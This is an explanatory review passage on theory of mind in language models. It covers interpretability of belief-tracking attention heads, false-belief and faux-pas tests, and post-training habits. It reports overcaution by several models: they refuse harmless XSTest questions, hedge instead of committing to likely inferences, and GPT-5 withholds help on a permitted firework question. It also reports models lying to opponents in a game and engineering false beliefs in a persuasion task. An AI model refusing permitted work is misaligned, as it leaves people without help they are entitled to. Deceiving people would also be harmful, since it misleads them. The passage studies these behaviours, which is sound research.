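A well-chosen pair of stories can show what kind of information a head carries. Suppose that in the first story a food truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane after Alice has gone, so she will look on Elm Avenue. In the second, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so she will also look there. The head's output from the first story then replaces its output in the second. If the head carries only the name of the street, the model's answer should stay the same. If it carries the information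 that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should now give the truck's old location in the second story, Juniper Lane.

Sahin and colleagues tested all 1,920 heads and found two largely separate groups. Heads that respond to whether a belief is out of date are mostly in layers 29–35, and heads that retrieve the answer are mostly in layers 36–46. When two stories differed in both respects, the sum of a head's two separate effects closely predicted its combined effect, with a correlation of 0.98 across heads. A second model, Gemma-2-27B-it, gave similar results.

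They then repeated the procedure on two tasks that don't involve anyone's beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the model has to say where the truck appears in the picture. The other uses a few lines of Python code. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so `b` keeps its old values when `a` changes, like a person who has left the room. The command `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too, like a person who is still watching.

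Largely the same heads mattered in all three tasks. The heads' effects correlated at 0.90 between the belief and code tasks, 0.85 between the photograph and code tasks, and 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks.

The same heads could still carry different signals in different tasks, so the researchers tried transferring the signal from one task to another. They measured how the outputs of 22 heads differed on average between outdated and up-to-date photographs, then added this difference while the model read about a belief. This changed the answer slightly more than adding the equivalent signal from belief stories did. On belief stories, the signal from code had 75% of the effect of the belief signal. On code, the belief signal had only 36% of the effect of code's own signal, so the model uses a shared mechanism for these tasks but doesn't process them identically.

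The signal seems to work by directing the later heads' attention. When Sahin and colleagues removed it from stories in which a character was mistaken, those heads shifted their attention from the old location in the text to the current one. Adding it to stories in which the character was right had the opposite effect.

### Whether a general mechanism is enough

These results may mean that the model has no special faculty for reasoning about minds, and that it compares a stored version of something with the latest version, treating a belief as one more stored version. In people, brain imaging suggests that one region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although some researchers question this. Sahin and colleagues found no sign in the model of a system dedicated to mental states, which is one definition of theory of mind, but they studied only simple first-order beliefs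 in three story templates.

On the other reading, a general mechanism is enough, because the broad definition of theory of mind doesn't require a separate one. The results are also evidence against the simplest form of the claim that models have memorised the tests. We would not expect a model that had only memorised Sally–Anne stories to use the same attention heads for a Python list.

Which reading matters more depends on how much beliefs behave like copies. A photograph of the truck on Elm Avenue stays the same after the truck moves, but Alice's belief can change, because she might hear about the move from a friend, guess it from the empty kerb, or forget where the truck was. A model has to work out what information has reached her before it can use the signal correctly. The model may fail the transparent-container stories at this earlier step, by marking a belief as out of date when the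 person can see the truth. This is a conjecture, since Sahin and colleagues did not run their swaps on such stories, but the same method could test it.

Other mistaken beliefs were never true, such as a woman's belief that atrial fibrillation is a heart attack. To recognise her mistake, an assistant needs to know what people tend to confuse and notice signs of that confusion in what she writes. A mechanism that compares old and new versions could help keep her belief separate from the facts once the assistant has identified it, but it wouldn't identify the belief.

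## How trained caution and fact-correction affect answers about other minds

A model can work out what someone believes and still give the wrong answer, because post-training may also have taught it to avoid guessing, to correct mistakes, or to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Researchers can test for such a habit by changing the question so that the habit no longer interferes. If the model then answers correctly, it already had the ability. Finding out where the habit came from is harder, because it requires comparing models that differ only in their training.

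### The remark about the curtains

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all now obsolete, with people on five kinds of psychological test, covering false beliefs, hints, irony, misdirection and faux pas. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. Follow-up experiments brought the total number of people to 1,907.

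GPT-4 scored higher than people on hints, irony and misdirection, and both people and models were almost perfect on the false-belief stories. But on the faux pas test, GPT-4 did much worse than people, while GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. Llama 2, the weakest model overall on the other tests, got a perfect score on the faux pas test in all but one of its chats.

A faux pas is a remark that the speaker would not have made if they had known more. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The question that counted was whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer was no. The GPT models recognised that Jill would be hurt, but they usually replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses said the speaker knew.

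Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might identify several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the most likely one but not commit to it. To test these, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly, which fits only the third explanation. GPT-3.5 also improved, though it still missed the faux pas on about 9% of items.

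A model that always assumed ignorance would also have got a perfect score, because the speaker didn't know the relevant fact in any of the stories. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. The speaker's remark suggested that they didn't know the fact, suggested that they did, or gave no clue. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction each time, as people's did. GPT-4 said that it couldn't tell much more often than people did (47% compared with 9% for the stories without a clue).

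Llama 2 failed this check. It answered "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance than when there was no clue, but it did not reliably change its answers when the remark suggested knowledge. For every story, it also answered that someone had made an offensive remark, even when nobody had. Its high score on the original test probably came from a tendency to answer that speakers didn't know.

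### Was GPT-4 too cautious?

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution came from OpenAI's efforts, including training, to stop its models from making things up, but they did not test this. The study included only chat models, so it could not show whether the caution was there before post-training. Preference training is therefore only a possible cause, as it was for the similar "not enough information" answers that Moghaddam and Honey got from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

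The study's reviewers disagreed about the explanation, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. One blamed safety training and thought the results showed human-level theory of mind. Another objected that a model too cautious to draw conclusions from incomplete information should also have failed the test on hints, because a hint also leaves the speaker's meaning unstated. In the published paper, Strachan and colleagues answer that a model can speculate freely about a hint but must commit to one conclusion on the faux pas question. This is plausible, but they did not try a version of the hints test that required the same commitment.

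A third reviewer thought GPT-4's answer about the draft's main example, a story about an apple pie, might be right, because the reviewer also found it unclear what the guest had known. Only 78% of people had given the expected answer to that story, so the researchers replaced it with the one about the curtains, on which 92% agreed.

The curtain story doesn't state what Lisa knew either. People infer that she didn't know the curtains were new because they assume a friend would not be cruel on purpose. An assistant that won't make this assumption may be more careful about evidence, but it will be less useful to Jill if she asks why Lisa was so rude. "She probably didn't realise they were new" would help her more than "it is unclear", and "probably" is still honest about the uncertainty.

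### When the user's own belief is false

Another habit, fact-correction, can appear when a user states a mistaken belief. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. In one task, the user writes "I believe that", followed by a claim, and then asks the model whether the user believes it. The correct answer is yes whether or not the claim is true. Another task asks the same question about a third person, such as Mary.

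| | "I believe", false claim | Drop from true claims | "Mary believes", false claim | Drop from true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 52.5% | 38.6% | 79% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later models | 62.6% | 34.3% | 95% | 1.6% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. In *Belief in the Machine*, a 2024 preprint of the same work, Suzgun and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 22.0%. Even the study's newer models are now out of date.

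The results for Mary show that most of the newer models could keep a false belief separate from the facts. They seem to have had trouble only when the person who held the belief was talking to them. A press release from the journal's publisher, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives a likely reason: models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. They couldn't correct Mary because she isn't in the conversation.

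### Testing the fact-checking explanation

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation. They gave the first-person questions to ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with different instructions about checking facts. The scores below are averages across four ways of stating a belief ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain").

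| Added instruction | Correct, true claims | Correct, false claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 48.3% |
| Must check the facts | 84.4% | 37.2% |
| May check the facts | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Fact-checking is not the job | 94.5% | 80.7% |

With the last instruction, the accuracy gap between true and false claims shrank from about 38 points to 14. One of the Qwen models rose from 33% to 96% on false claims after "I believe", so it was able to answer the question. The habit was also not universal, since the largest Llama and Gemma models scored 93% and 97% without any added instruction.

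The models' written reasoning fits the same explanation. When a user "supposed" that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, one Gemma model pointed out that Urban II had called it and that the rulers were Muslim. It then answered no, as if the user had asked whether the claim was true. In about 43% of 9,000 sampled answers, the models mainly checked the facts. On false claims, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

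Someone who writes "I seriously doubt that" is mistaken if the claim is true, and the models did worse on true claims (54.4%) than on false ones (69.1%). They seem to have been checking whether the user was right, since a model that only reported whether the claim was true would have done better on the true ones.

The experiment leaves some doubt about why the instruction worked. Besides telling the models not to fact-check, the instruction reminded them that the question was about the user's stated belief, which might have helped by itself. The right answer was also always "yes", so anything that made the models more likely to say yes would have raised their scores. Nguyen and Salim varied the position of "yes" among the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for the word "yes".

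They guarded against this in a further experiment by reducing how much models attended to the claim while answering. Llama 3.1 8B then acknowledged false beliefs 71% of the time, up from 59%. It still did almost as well when asked whether the false claims were true (80%, down from 83%), so it had not simply become more agreeable. Of the other nine models, one got worse and the rest showed little or no benefit.

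Fact-checking is a well-supported explanation of the errors, but nobody has shown that preference training causes the fact-checking. All ten models had been through post-training, so the study had no models without it for comparison, and Suzgun and colleagues mention training data only as a possible cause. A model could have learned to correct people from corrections in ordinary text, from example answers, or from judges who preferred truthful replies.

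People also seldom ask whether they believe what they have just said they believe, so a cooperative reader might take the test question to mean "Am I right?" In many conversations, that reading would serve the user well. If the daughter writes that she thinks atrial fibrillation is a heart attack, she needs a correction far more than confirmation that she thinks so. The habit of correcting beliefs does more harm when the belief itself matters. Nature Asia gives the example of mental health doctors, who often have to acknowledge a patient's false belief to diagnose and treat them. An assistant taking notes for such a doctor should record what the patient believes.

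### Refusing the words

Training for harmlessness can produce a cruder misreading, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it contains a dangerous-sounding word. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions of this kind, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 harmful questions with similar wording. Some of the models tested had a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.

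| Model | Harmless questions refused outright | Harmless questions partly refused | Harmful questions refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

When a person asked about getting a can of coke, Llama 2 replied that it couldn't help them obtain illegal drugs. The word "can" makes it obvious that they wanted a drink, so the model seems to have misunderstood the request. In other cases, it evidently did understand. Asked about ways to kill time at an airport, Llama 2 with its original prompt first declined to promote anything harmful, then suggested ways to pass the time. It also refused outright to answer 24 of 25 questions about violence or crime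 in safe settings such as video games and sport, although it mostly recognised the setting.

Röttger and colleagues think the models had learned simple rules, such as refusing requests that contain "killing". If such words appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, a model could do well in training without considering what the person wanted. Data from workers who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour could easily have this bias, but the researchers could not check because Meta had not published Llama 2's training data. Prompts can also cause the problem. Adding a safety prompt to Mistral 7B, without further training, raised its full and partial refusals from 1.6% to 18.8%.

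Models have since become much better at these particular questions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that in August 2026, six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 0.4–2.8% of XSTest's harmless questions. But they refused 15.2–45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of requests that look unsafe but are not. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on its questions or similar ones without solving the general problem of refusing harmless requests.

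*SSP-Bench* (2026) also finds that the trade-off persists. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, with a correlation of 0.84. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. On average, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities.

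A model that rarely refuses harmless requests may understand what people want, or it may rarely refuse anything. Mistral 7B answered nearly all the harmless questions in XSTest, but also most of the harmful ones. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biological research requests, therefore includes 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. Eight of the models refused these at least 95% of the time, while seven others refused them between 9% and 73% of the time.

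### Judging the answer instead of the asker

In August 2025, OpenAI changed its safety training to depend less on guessing a user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company had previously trained models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. This worked for openly malicious requests but not for requests whose answers could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes.

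OpenAI's o3 was asked about the electrical set-up for igniting a firework from a distance. It gave detailed figures when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused when slightly different wording made the same request sound more suspicious. A bomb-maker could therefore get the figures by wording the question carefully, while an honest person who worded it badly could be refused. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, written for the public, notes that the question could come from someone preparing a Fourth of July display, doing a school project, or building explosives. However well a model understands people, it cannot tell from the message which of these is true.

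The new method, first used in GPT-5, scores the reply on two scales from 0 to 1 and multiplies the results:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score depends on how much a reply would help someone do harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that full instructions score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general guidance, and the model no longer has to choose between complying fully and refusing.

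The user's purpose still matters in two ways. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would otherwise provide. Replies also score higher on helpfulness if they serve the user's "underlying well-being and goals", including by suggesting safe alternatives. To do this well, a model has to work out what the person is trying to achieve. The change mainly limits the damage when a model guesses wrong about whether someone means harm.

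Yuan and colleagues' study is the only one in this section that shows that post-training caused the change in behaviour. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with old safety training and one with new, that were meant to differ only in that training. Reviewers compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illegal behaviour. They judged the new version's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the old version's 30%, with the rest ties. They rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old version's.

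However, the researchers changed both the example answers and the reward, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of training on scored replies. It also did not measure whether either version understood its users' purposes better. A model could become more helpful just by learning to give everyone safe, general advice.

GPT-5's reply to the firework question shows how this can leave an honest user with less help. It declined to give the figures and made its advice conditional on the reader "working on a permitted, professional display". A licensed professional who sent the first version of the question would have got detailed figures from o3, but GPT-5 would have given them references to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

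## Whether models act on what others know

An assistant told that it is talking to a cardiac nurse may still begin its reply by explaining what atrial fibrillation is, even though it would correctly say, if asked, that cardiac nurses know the term. Researchers who test functional theory of mind therefore have the model choose an action rather than answer a question about what someone knows.

### An opponent who always plays rock

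Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken because they only measure whether a model can predict what others will do. We can assume that a person who predicts someone's behaviour will also use the prediction, but we can't assume this of language models, because their answers to different questions about the same situation are often inconsistent.

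Their main example is rock-paper-scissors, played for 100 rounds against an opponent that makes the same move every time. After a few rounds of rock, a player should answer with paper for the rest of the game. The researchers measured how far each model fell short of this:

regret per round = (best possible score − actual score) / number of rounds

A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so perfect play has a regret of 0 and random play has a regret of about 1. The researchers also had each model predict the opponent's next move, and calculated the regret the model would have had if it had acted on those predictions.

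| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had used them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base model | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| A simple program that learns from past rounds | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The Llama 2 models nearly always predicted the opponent's move, and then played almost at random. Random play is the safe choice against an unknown opponent because the opponent can't exploit it, but it wastes points against one who never changes.

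At all three sizes of Llama 2, the chat version predicted slightly worse than the base model but lost slightly fewer points. Riemer and colleagues find this unsurprising, since post-training moves a model away from predicting what comes next and towards making decisions in an interaction. The differences in points are small compared with their margins of error, so they are only weak evidence that post-training helps a model act on what it predicts.

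Part of the gap is unrelated to perspective-taking. In a later experiment, the researchers told Llama 3 70B which move the opponent was about to make, so it had nothing left to infer about the opponent. Its regret was still 0.24, three times that of the simple program, which had to learn both the rules and the opponent's habits by playing. The model must have had trouble working out the best reply from a long prompt full of past rounds and payoffs.

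A model can also play well without accurately predicting its opponent's moves. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 predicted the moves of unchanging opponents correctly just 64% of the time, yet its regret against them was only 0.07. Its regret rose to 0.91 against opponents that responded to its previous moves. All these models are now obsolete, and GPT-5 has since done about as well as people or better against adaptive opponents in Sohail and colleagues' games.

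### The mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models use an inference about someone's knowledge when nobody asks for it. Each of their 1,147 stories is two sentences long. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

1. Is Mary aware of the mould?
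2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The correct answers are that Mary isn't aware, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable. The second and third answers depend on the first, but their questions don't mention what Mary knows. Those two questions therefore test whether the model considers her knowledge unprompted, which it would also need to do when acting. None of the three tests functional theory of mind in the full sense, because the model only predicts and judges Mary's action and doesn't act itself.

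| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so scores far below this mean that a model was consistently making the same mistake, judging Mary as if she knew about the mould. The same error appears in GPT-4o's written reasoning about another story, in which a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there. It assumed that the neighbour knew what the reader knew. Epley and colleagues' students made a similar mistake with the sarcastic messages.

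Gu and colleagues then put each model's own answer to the first question into the prompt for the other two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on predicting what people would do and from 25% to 84% on judging whether it was reasonable. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42% on the judgment question. A general instruction to think step by step helped much less, raising Claude's scores to only 77% and 39%. The models could often use the inference when the prompt included it, but telling them to think step by step did not ensure that they made it.

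A model might take the question about reasonableness to ask whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea, to which the answer is no. The question about what Mary will do doesn't have this ambiguity, and GPT-5 did no better on it than the older Claude 3 Opus. Scores on that question also varied with the subject of the story. For stories about healthcare products, they were close to the awareness scores. The researchers suggest this may be an effect of safety training, but they did not test it.

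### Ask, tell or pass

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), the model plays a game for points as player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. It reads a story in which players enter and leave a room and put objects into closed containers. It then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before the answer, the model can tell any player what a container holds, ask any player about one, or pass. Its team loses half a point if it tells or asks, and loses nothing if it passes.

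In one story, everyone is in the room when B puts an apple in the bag. After B leaves, D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag.

B still believes it is the apple. If the model passes, B will answer wrongly and the team will score nothing. If the model tells B about the ball, the team loses half a point and earns 1, a net gain of half a point.

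In another story, C puts an orange in the bag, B leaves, and then C leaves. Nothing else happens, and B must again say what is in the bag. This time B is right, so passing earns a full point and telling earns half. Claude Opus 4.6 told B about the orange when it had to respond with only an action. When it could reason first, it wrote that B had seen the orange go in, and it passed.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 types of story, with ten versions of each. Ten people also played one version of each type and did well on all the tasks. They came from online groups interested in AI alignment and were probably more attentive than most people, so their scores show that the stories are clear but don't show how well people in general would do.

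Without written reasoning, most older models did no better than chance. Several newer ones matched the human participants on tasks about what others know, but none did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. To find out why, Ackerman gave some of the more capable models two easier versions of the game. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The other kept the story but asked what a player knew or believed instead of asking for an action.

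| What the model has to judge | Acting on the story | Acting on a list of who knows what | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a teammate knows the contents | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether a teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (Sally–Anne question) |
| Whether the model itself knows the contents | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |

Seven models took the action tests, and six of these answered the questions. Always choosing the same action would score 50%.

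These models' results with the list show that they understood the rules and could choose the right action when given each player's beliefs. Their answers to the questions show that they could also work out a teammate's false belief from the story when asked. They had trouble working out the belief and choosing the action at once, with no room to write down the intermediate step. Ackerman concludes that they are poor at tracking what players know in a form they can use to make decisions. Weaker models had a further problem, since the list did not consistently help six of the seven that Ackerman tried.

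The 99.7% and 64.3% scores are not fully comparable because they cover different kinds of story. Ackerman scored the Sally–Anne question only on stories in which the teammate was wrong, whereas half of the action score comes from stories in which the teammate was right and the model should have passed. A model that always told its teammate the answer would score 50% for its actions even if it could answer every Sally–Anne question. The two scores for whether a teammate *knows* the contents cover the same kinds of story, and they differ by only about six points. The 64.3% is also an average of very different results. GPT-5.2 scored 98.3% when it had to act on true and false beliefs, while the other six models scored between 53% and 63%.

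A simple rule of telling any teammate who has left the room would produce much the same pattern as those six models. In the task about whether a teammate knows the contents, the teammate who needs telling is always outside and the one who doesn't is always inside, so the rule always works. In the task of distinguishing true from false beliefs, the teammate is outside in both cases, so the rule is right only half the time. There is also evidence that models do more than follow this rule. When Ackerman added irrelevant events to the stories, the scores of models that had done well barely changed, but their scores fell when there were more changes in what players knew or believed, as we would expect if the models were tracking those changes.

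### Failing to notice one's own ignorance

The worst results came from stories in which the model's own player left the room. In one, C puts an apple in the box, and the player leaves while the other three stay. The player will have to say what is in the box. Ackerman counts asking B as correct, because someone may have moved the apple. GPT-5 passed instead of asking when it answered immediately, but asked B when it could reason first.

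Some of the models' low score could reflect a reasonable bet, however. Asking a truthful teammate guarantees half a point, while passing earns a full point if the apple is still there. Passing is therefore better if there is more than a 50% chance that nobody has swapped the apple, and the rules don't specify how likely a swap is. But the models also did badly when Ackerman asked whether they knew for certain what the container held, and no points depended on that answer. They seem to have overlooked that the contents could change in their absence.

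An assistant could describe a shared document incorrectly if a colleague has edited it since the assistant last read it, so it should check the current version first. An assistant that doesn't recognise the limits of its information also has no reason to ask a user for more.

### Where the telling habit might come from

With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all of Ackerman's main tasks. The largest improvement was in withholding information that nobody needed or that would have helped an opponent. Without written reasoning, models tended to share information with whichever player had to answer, even a teammate who already knew it or an opponent.

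Training for helpfulness could explain why models tell an opponent the answer. If judges usually prefer replies that share more information, a model could learn to answer any question it sees, no matter who has to answer it. Ackerman's study does not test this explanation, because it doesn't compare any model before and after preference training. A model could also have picked up the habit from stories, where a character who knows something important usually tells the others. Or it could be following a shortcut like the rule about teammates who have left the room.

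If helpfulness training causes this habit, it has not removed the ability to hold back, because the same model, with the same training, often passed correctly when it could reason. For a user such as the cardiac nurse, the habit would mostly be a nuisance.

Reasoning also made models better at deceiving opponents, which the rules of the game allow. They were more willing to give up half a point to lie, and better at choosing when a lie would benefit them. The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests that character training may be responsible. If so, training changed how models use the ability, not whether they have it.

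### Choosing the same word

In Ackerman's game, one player can give another the missing information. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), the players cannot communicate. Two copies of a model each play a character, see the same four words in random order, and win if they pick the same word. In one game, the characters are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The instructions state what each player knows, and the best choice depends on this.

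- **Both know who the other is.** They should choose "stitches", which suits both professions.
- **Only the tailor knows who the other is.** The surgeon can't tell that "stitches" is a shared word and should choose "scalpel", trusting the tailor to expect this. The tailor should therefore choose "scalpel" too.
- **Neither knows who the other is.** Their professions are no use as a guide, so they should choose "bicycle", the word that has nothing to do with either.

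Fourteen models each played ten sets of characters in all three conditions, with three different prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. When only one player knew its partner's identity, most of the other models agreed on it in just 20–30% of games, compared with about 6% for blind guessing. The player who knew more usually caused the failure by choosing its own word or the shared one, as if its partner had the same information.

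When neither player knew the other's identity, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what each player knew. Most other models still succeeded in only 10–30% of games with that prompt, and almost always failed with the other prompts. Usually at least one player picked the word that suited its own character. Some models described both players' knowledge correctly in their reasoning and still chose the wrong word, so tracking what others know was not their only difficulty.

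The study is a pilot, and its results are better evidence about small models than about the leading ones. Twelve of the fourteen models were open models with at most 31 billion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only frontier model. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so its judgments about which word belongs to whom may have matched the expected answers unusually well. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people, who might not find "bicycle" the obvious choice either.

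### Teams in a simulated house

More realistic tests add physical tasks and limits on communication. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents move objects around a simulated house. Each agent knew things the others didn't, couldn't enter some rooms, and could send only a few messages. To ensure that the difficulty lay in sharing knowledge and not in handling objects, the researchers discarded any task the agents could not complete when they all had full information.

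On average, the seven models, including GPT-5.4 and a Gemini Pro model, completed about 5% of the hard tasks in a single attempt but correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew. No model completed the same hard task in all three attempts.

The gap between knowing and doing also depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. A program wrote the hard tasks from a set of examples, 90% of which were tasks that leading models had failed. On the standard set, where that share was 80%, models on average completed 19% of the tasks and answered 19% of the belief questions correctly, so there was no overall gap. Gemini Flash did better at the tasks (42.5%) than at the questions (27.5%).

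Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet an object had to go on but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and chosen the wrong cabinet. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner could not enter.

However, models can fail complex tasks for many reasons. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, had one character use speech, movement, gaze and facial expression to guide or mislead another about which of two boxes held a reward. Instructing models to consider the other character's beliefs made no reliable difference. But most of the 11 small vision-language models they tested could not produce coherent signals, so the test reveals little about whether they would have acted on a belief. *ToMAS* (2026) suggests that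 poor reasoning about partners explains only some of the failures of AI agents that work in teams, and that others are due to the tools or the way the team is organised.

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tries to separate the causes of failure by testing each stage on its own: what is true, what each person has had access to, what they believe, what they would decide, and what happens when the model carries out the plan. In some runs, the model receives the correct beliefs in advance, so any failure must come from a later stage. In one task, the schedule for five meetings that looks best to one person is impossible to another, because only the second person knows that a time slot is blocked.

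### Changing what someone believes

A false-belief story can be turned around, so that the model has to bring about the false belief. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models goals such as this: Olivia is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception, but Olivia believes that the laptop is in the break room. The model can't tell Olivia anything. It has to control what she sees:

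1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, where she sees it.
2. Move Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she is away.

Reversing the last two steps would fail, because Olivia would see the laptop being taken away. Other goals combined several beliefs, or involved one character's beliefs about another's. For each goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal was met and asked the models questions about the story, so that answering and acting could be compared directly. The percentages below are calculated from the researchers' counts for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

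| | Answered every question about the story | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| People | Not tested | 55% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but less than half as good at acting. Some of this drop comes from planning, since the model can consider each question separately but has to achieve every part of a goal at once. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so the gap is not inherent to language models. It achieved 74 goals for which it got at least one question wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to work as agents may have made them better at problems that call for action.

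GPT-5's lead over people needs some qualification. The 40 participants used a drag-and-drop display because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not pass two practice tasks. GPT-5's success rate also varied more than people's when the researchers moved the same goals to another setting, such as from a hotel to a wedding reception, which should make no difference to someone reasoning only about who has seen what.

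All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. An assistant trying to inform someone usually has the easier task of producing true beliefs. But the tests are also simpler than real conversations, because their characters go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they see. The daughter asking about her father will already have beliefs, and the assistant cannot learn them from a list of goals.

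## The same models before and after post-training

An assistant that misjudges people may have inherited the weakness from its base model or acquired it in post-training. Researchers can find out which by giving both versions the same test. This is possible with open models because developers often release the base model along with the assistant. Three large comparisons from the first half of 2026 had different results. In one, instruction tuning made no clear difference to how well models judged what a character believed. In the other two, post-trained models were worse than their base models at predicting what people did, although in one of these they were better at predicting simple, one-off decisions.

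### David, Marta and the wine

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models from five families on 192 short passages. In one, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back, and the passage breaks off at either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". In other versions, David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer changes from the garage to the fridge. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge". Base models can handle this format as well as assistants can, unlike the formats of many earlier tests.

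Only 14 of the 41 models gave reliably different answers depending on whether David had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models were versions of OLMo 2 13B, from the Allen Institute for AI, which reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. The base version was among the top performers, along with the tuned ones. Across models, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. After the analysis accounted for size, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning made a significant difference.

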